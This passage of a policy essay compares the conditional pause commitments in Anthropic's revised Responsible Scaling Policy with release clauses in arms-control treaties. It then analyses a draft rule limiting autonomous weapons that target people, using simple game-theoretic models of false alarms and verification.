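The new commitments cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and its own protections are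 weaker than theirs. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the clause first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's risk thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

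Williams and Freund observe that the rewrite reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections that it could lower if competitors did not match them, but it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because evidence about competitors is scarce, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know whether its conditions apply. Its policy doesn't require a pause when it is unsure, whereas the naval treaty's limit stayed in force despite doubt until a government gave notice. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps these commitments and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, without requiring it to.

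### Do release clauses invite each side to assume the worst?

Under a conditional limit, an official who wants a forbidden weapon needs only a plausible report that the rival is building one. Each government knows the other has such officials, so each becomes less confident that the limit will last, and that doubt alone can end it. A developer eager to release a model can likewise persuade itself that it has lost its lead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

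But leaving the clause out does not remove the temptation. Armies usually answer a breach with a breach whatever the text says, and without a clause they do so with no notice, no standard of evidence and no agreed way to return to the limit. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They add that the old escape clause gave the company a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models.

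The history of gas weapons suggests that a clause releasing a country from a limit is safer if it takes effect when an enemy openly uses the weapon, rather than when a government believes its rival is preparing to use it, because open use leaves much less room for suspicion. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. The declarations did not lead them to assume that an enemy had broken it in the Second World War, probably because soldiers notice a gas attack at once.

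Drafters can also set a standard of evidence for ending a limit. Suppose an intelligence source has a 5 percent chance each year of reporting a breach that never happened. If one such report ends the limit, the limit has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if everyone complies. If two independent sources must report a breach in the same year, the chance rises to about 98 percent. But requiring two sources means real breaches take longer to confirm. If each source has a 50 percent chance per year of noticing a breach, confirmation takes two years on average with one source and four with two, and four years is much of the delay possible before deterrence fails.

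### Who may waive the limit, and who must know?

A waiver lets officials set a limit aside for their own reasons, whatever rivals have done. A commander under attack can't wait for a cabinet meeting, which is an argument for letting someone close to the fighting grant waivers. But that person also has the strongest reason to grant them. Directive 3000.09 gives the power to a senior official and attaches few conditions.

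The two release clauses come with stricter procedures. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company must publish the new text and list the changes by the day it takes effect. Under the naval treaty, a country at war could suspend its obligations immediately but had to tell the other parties which ones it was suspending. After the war, the parties had to consult on a date for restoring them. A limit on military AI needs a similar provision for restoring it, because a waiver with no end date can outlast the emergency.

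Telling a rival about a waiver gives up surprise. It may still be worthwhile if the waiver covers only one region, because the rival then knows that the limit applies everywhere else.

Governments face a similar choice about whether to publish accidents. Publishing them helps other armed forces avoid the same fault and gives voters a better idea of the harm a weapon does. It also shows an enemy where the weapon fails, and officers who expect public embarrassment may report less. Collecting incidents in the Senate's proposed repository would not by itself settle who may read about them.

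Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its risk reports, but it discloses that it has done so and tries to explain briefly why. In some cases it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. An army could make a similar compromise by publishing the number and type of its accidents, withholding details of its sensors, and giving the full file to a legislative committee. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still decides what to remove and must seek outside review only under narrow conditions. An army that chose its own redactions and reviewers would be just as hard to hold to account.

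### Measures that need no inspectors

Governments have long used simple measures to keep accidents and exercises from looking like attacks. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. The naval treaty of 1936 required governments to disclose a warship's planned size, speed and guns four months before its keel was laid.

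A state could announce large tests of autonomous drones in advance, so that foreign radar operators don't mistake 500 drones taking off together for an attack. The announcement would reveal the date and place of the test but not the drones' code, and the state could make it whether or not its rival did the same.

Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. That agreement required American and Soviet ships to keep clear of one another and forbade them from simulating attacks by aiming their weapons. New rules could set how far an autonomous vessel keeps from other ships and what signal it gives before using force. Foreign captains would not need to know how the vessel's software worked, because they could watch what the vessel did.

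An uncrewed vessel has no captain to answer the radio, so its owner would need to staff a contact point ashore. A rival could also exploit a published rule. If a patrol boat always turns away at 500 metres, a few fishing boats can drive it out of a channel.

These measures can also weaken the case for a limit. In the two-state model, they reduce r, the risk that each state creates for both by dropping its limit. In the conditional example, if both states drop the limit, cutting r from 2 to 0.9 improves the outcome from −5 to −2.8. But each state would then gain by dropping the limit while the other kept it, so the conditional limit becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A hotline is still worth having because it makes accidents less dangerous, but it can't replace the limit.

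### A draft limit and three rivals

The following draft forbids autonomous targeting of people except in defence of a marked position. Its details are illustrative.

1. Our forces will not use a weapon to select and attack people unless a human has chosen those people as the target.
2. Troops may use such a weapon to defend a position they occupy if it is fixed to the ground and fires only inside a marked perimeter. They must fence civilians out, and a soldier on site must watch the weapon and be able to switch it off.
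3. The army may research and test mobile versions and keep a small, published number in storage.
4. If two independent sources confirm that an enemy is using mobile versions, the head of government may suspend the first rule against that enemy for 90 days, outside populated areas. Only the legislature may extend the suspension.
5. The government will announce each suspension when it begins. Within 30 days, it will report any death of a civilian or friendly soldier caused by such a weapon, and give the full record to a legislative committee.

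Schelling would probably object to the second rule, because gas "only for defending forces" was one of his examples of a line that is hard to agree on. An advancing army can claim to be defending ground it has just taken. The draft therefore relies on two things people can see, a fence and a weapon that can't move. Similarly, a 1996 protocol on landmines requires armies to fence and monitor the areas where they lay certain long-lasting mines. The exception still puts wounded or surrendering soldiers inside the perimeter at risk, because they would depend on the person watching to switch the weapon off in time.

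The exception for fixed defences could also make the limit easier to keep. With the conditional limit's values in the two-state model, a state loses 3 points through harm and risk if it drops the limit, and 4 through military disadvantage if it keeps the limit while the other state does not. If fixed defences recovered more than a quarter of that disadvantage and caused little of the harm, the limit would be worth keeping even alone. No public data show whether they would, and an army that mostly attacks would recover less than one that mostly defends.

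If the rival keeps a matching rule, the main danger is a false alarm. Suppose a drone kills a squad and nobody knows whether a pilot chose the target. A state that drops its limit at once on a false alarm scores −1 in that period and −5 in the next, after its rival responds, instead of 0 in both. If the alarm is real, a state that waits one period to check loses only 1 point. Over two periods, waiting is better if the chance of a false alarm is more than one in seven. That supports requiring two sources, although in a real battle a state could lose much more by waiting one period.

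If the rival drops its rule openly, the state can confirm this quickly and respond within weeks using its stored weapons. The suspension covers only that enemy and excludes populated areas, where mistakes would kill the most civilians. The head of government can decline to suspend the rule, which would be right if the fixed defences had already made it worth keeping even without the rival. A rival that builds thousands of mobile weapons but has not yet used them is harder to handle. The fourth rule does not apply until the rival attacks, and by then a small reserve may be too little. A drafter could let the army match the rival's production while still forbidding use, though both sides would then have large stocks ready if either suddenly abandoned the limit.

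The draft is weakest against secret cheating. A rival whose restraint depends on the other side's has no reason to cheat while it believes the other side is complying. But a rival that values the weapon more could hide thousands of drones until the first day of a war. Fixed defences and research into countermeasures would reduce the damage, and wreckage and survivors' accounts would soon provide evidence, but only after the first troops hit had died. A state that expects the first week to decide the war should either allow the limit to be suspended on the word of one source, accepting more false alarms, or not adopt it.
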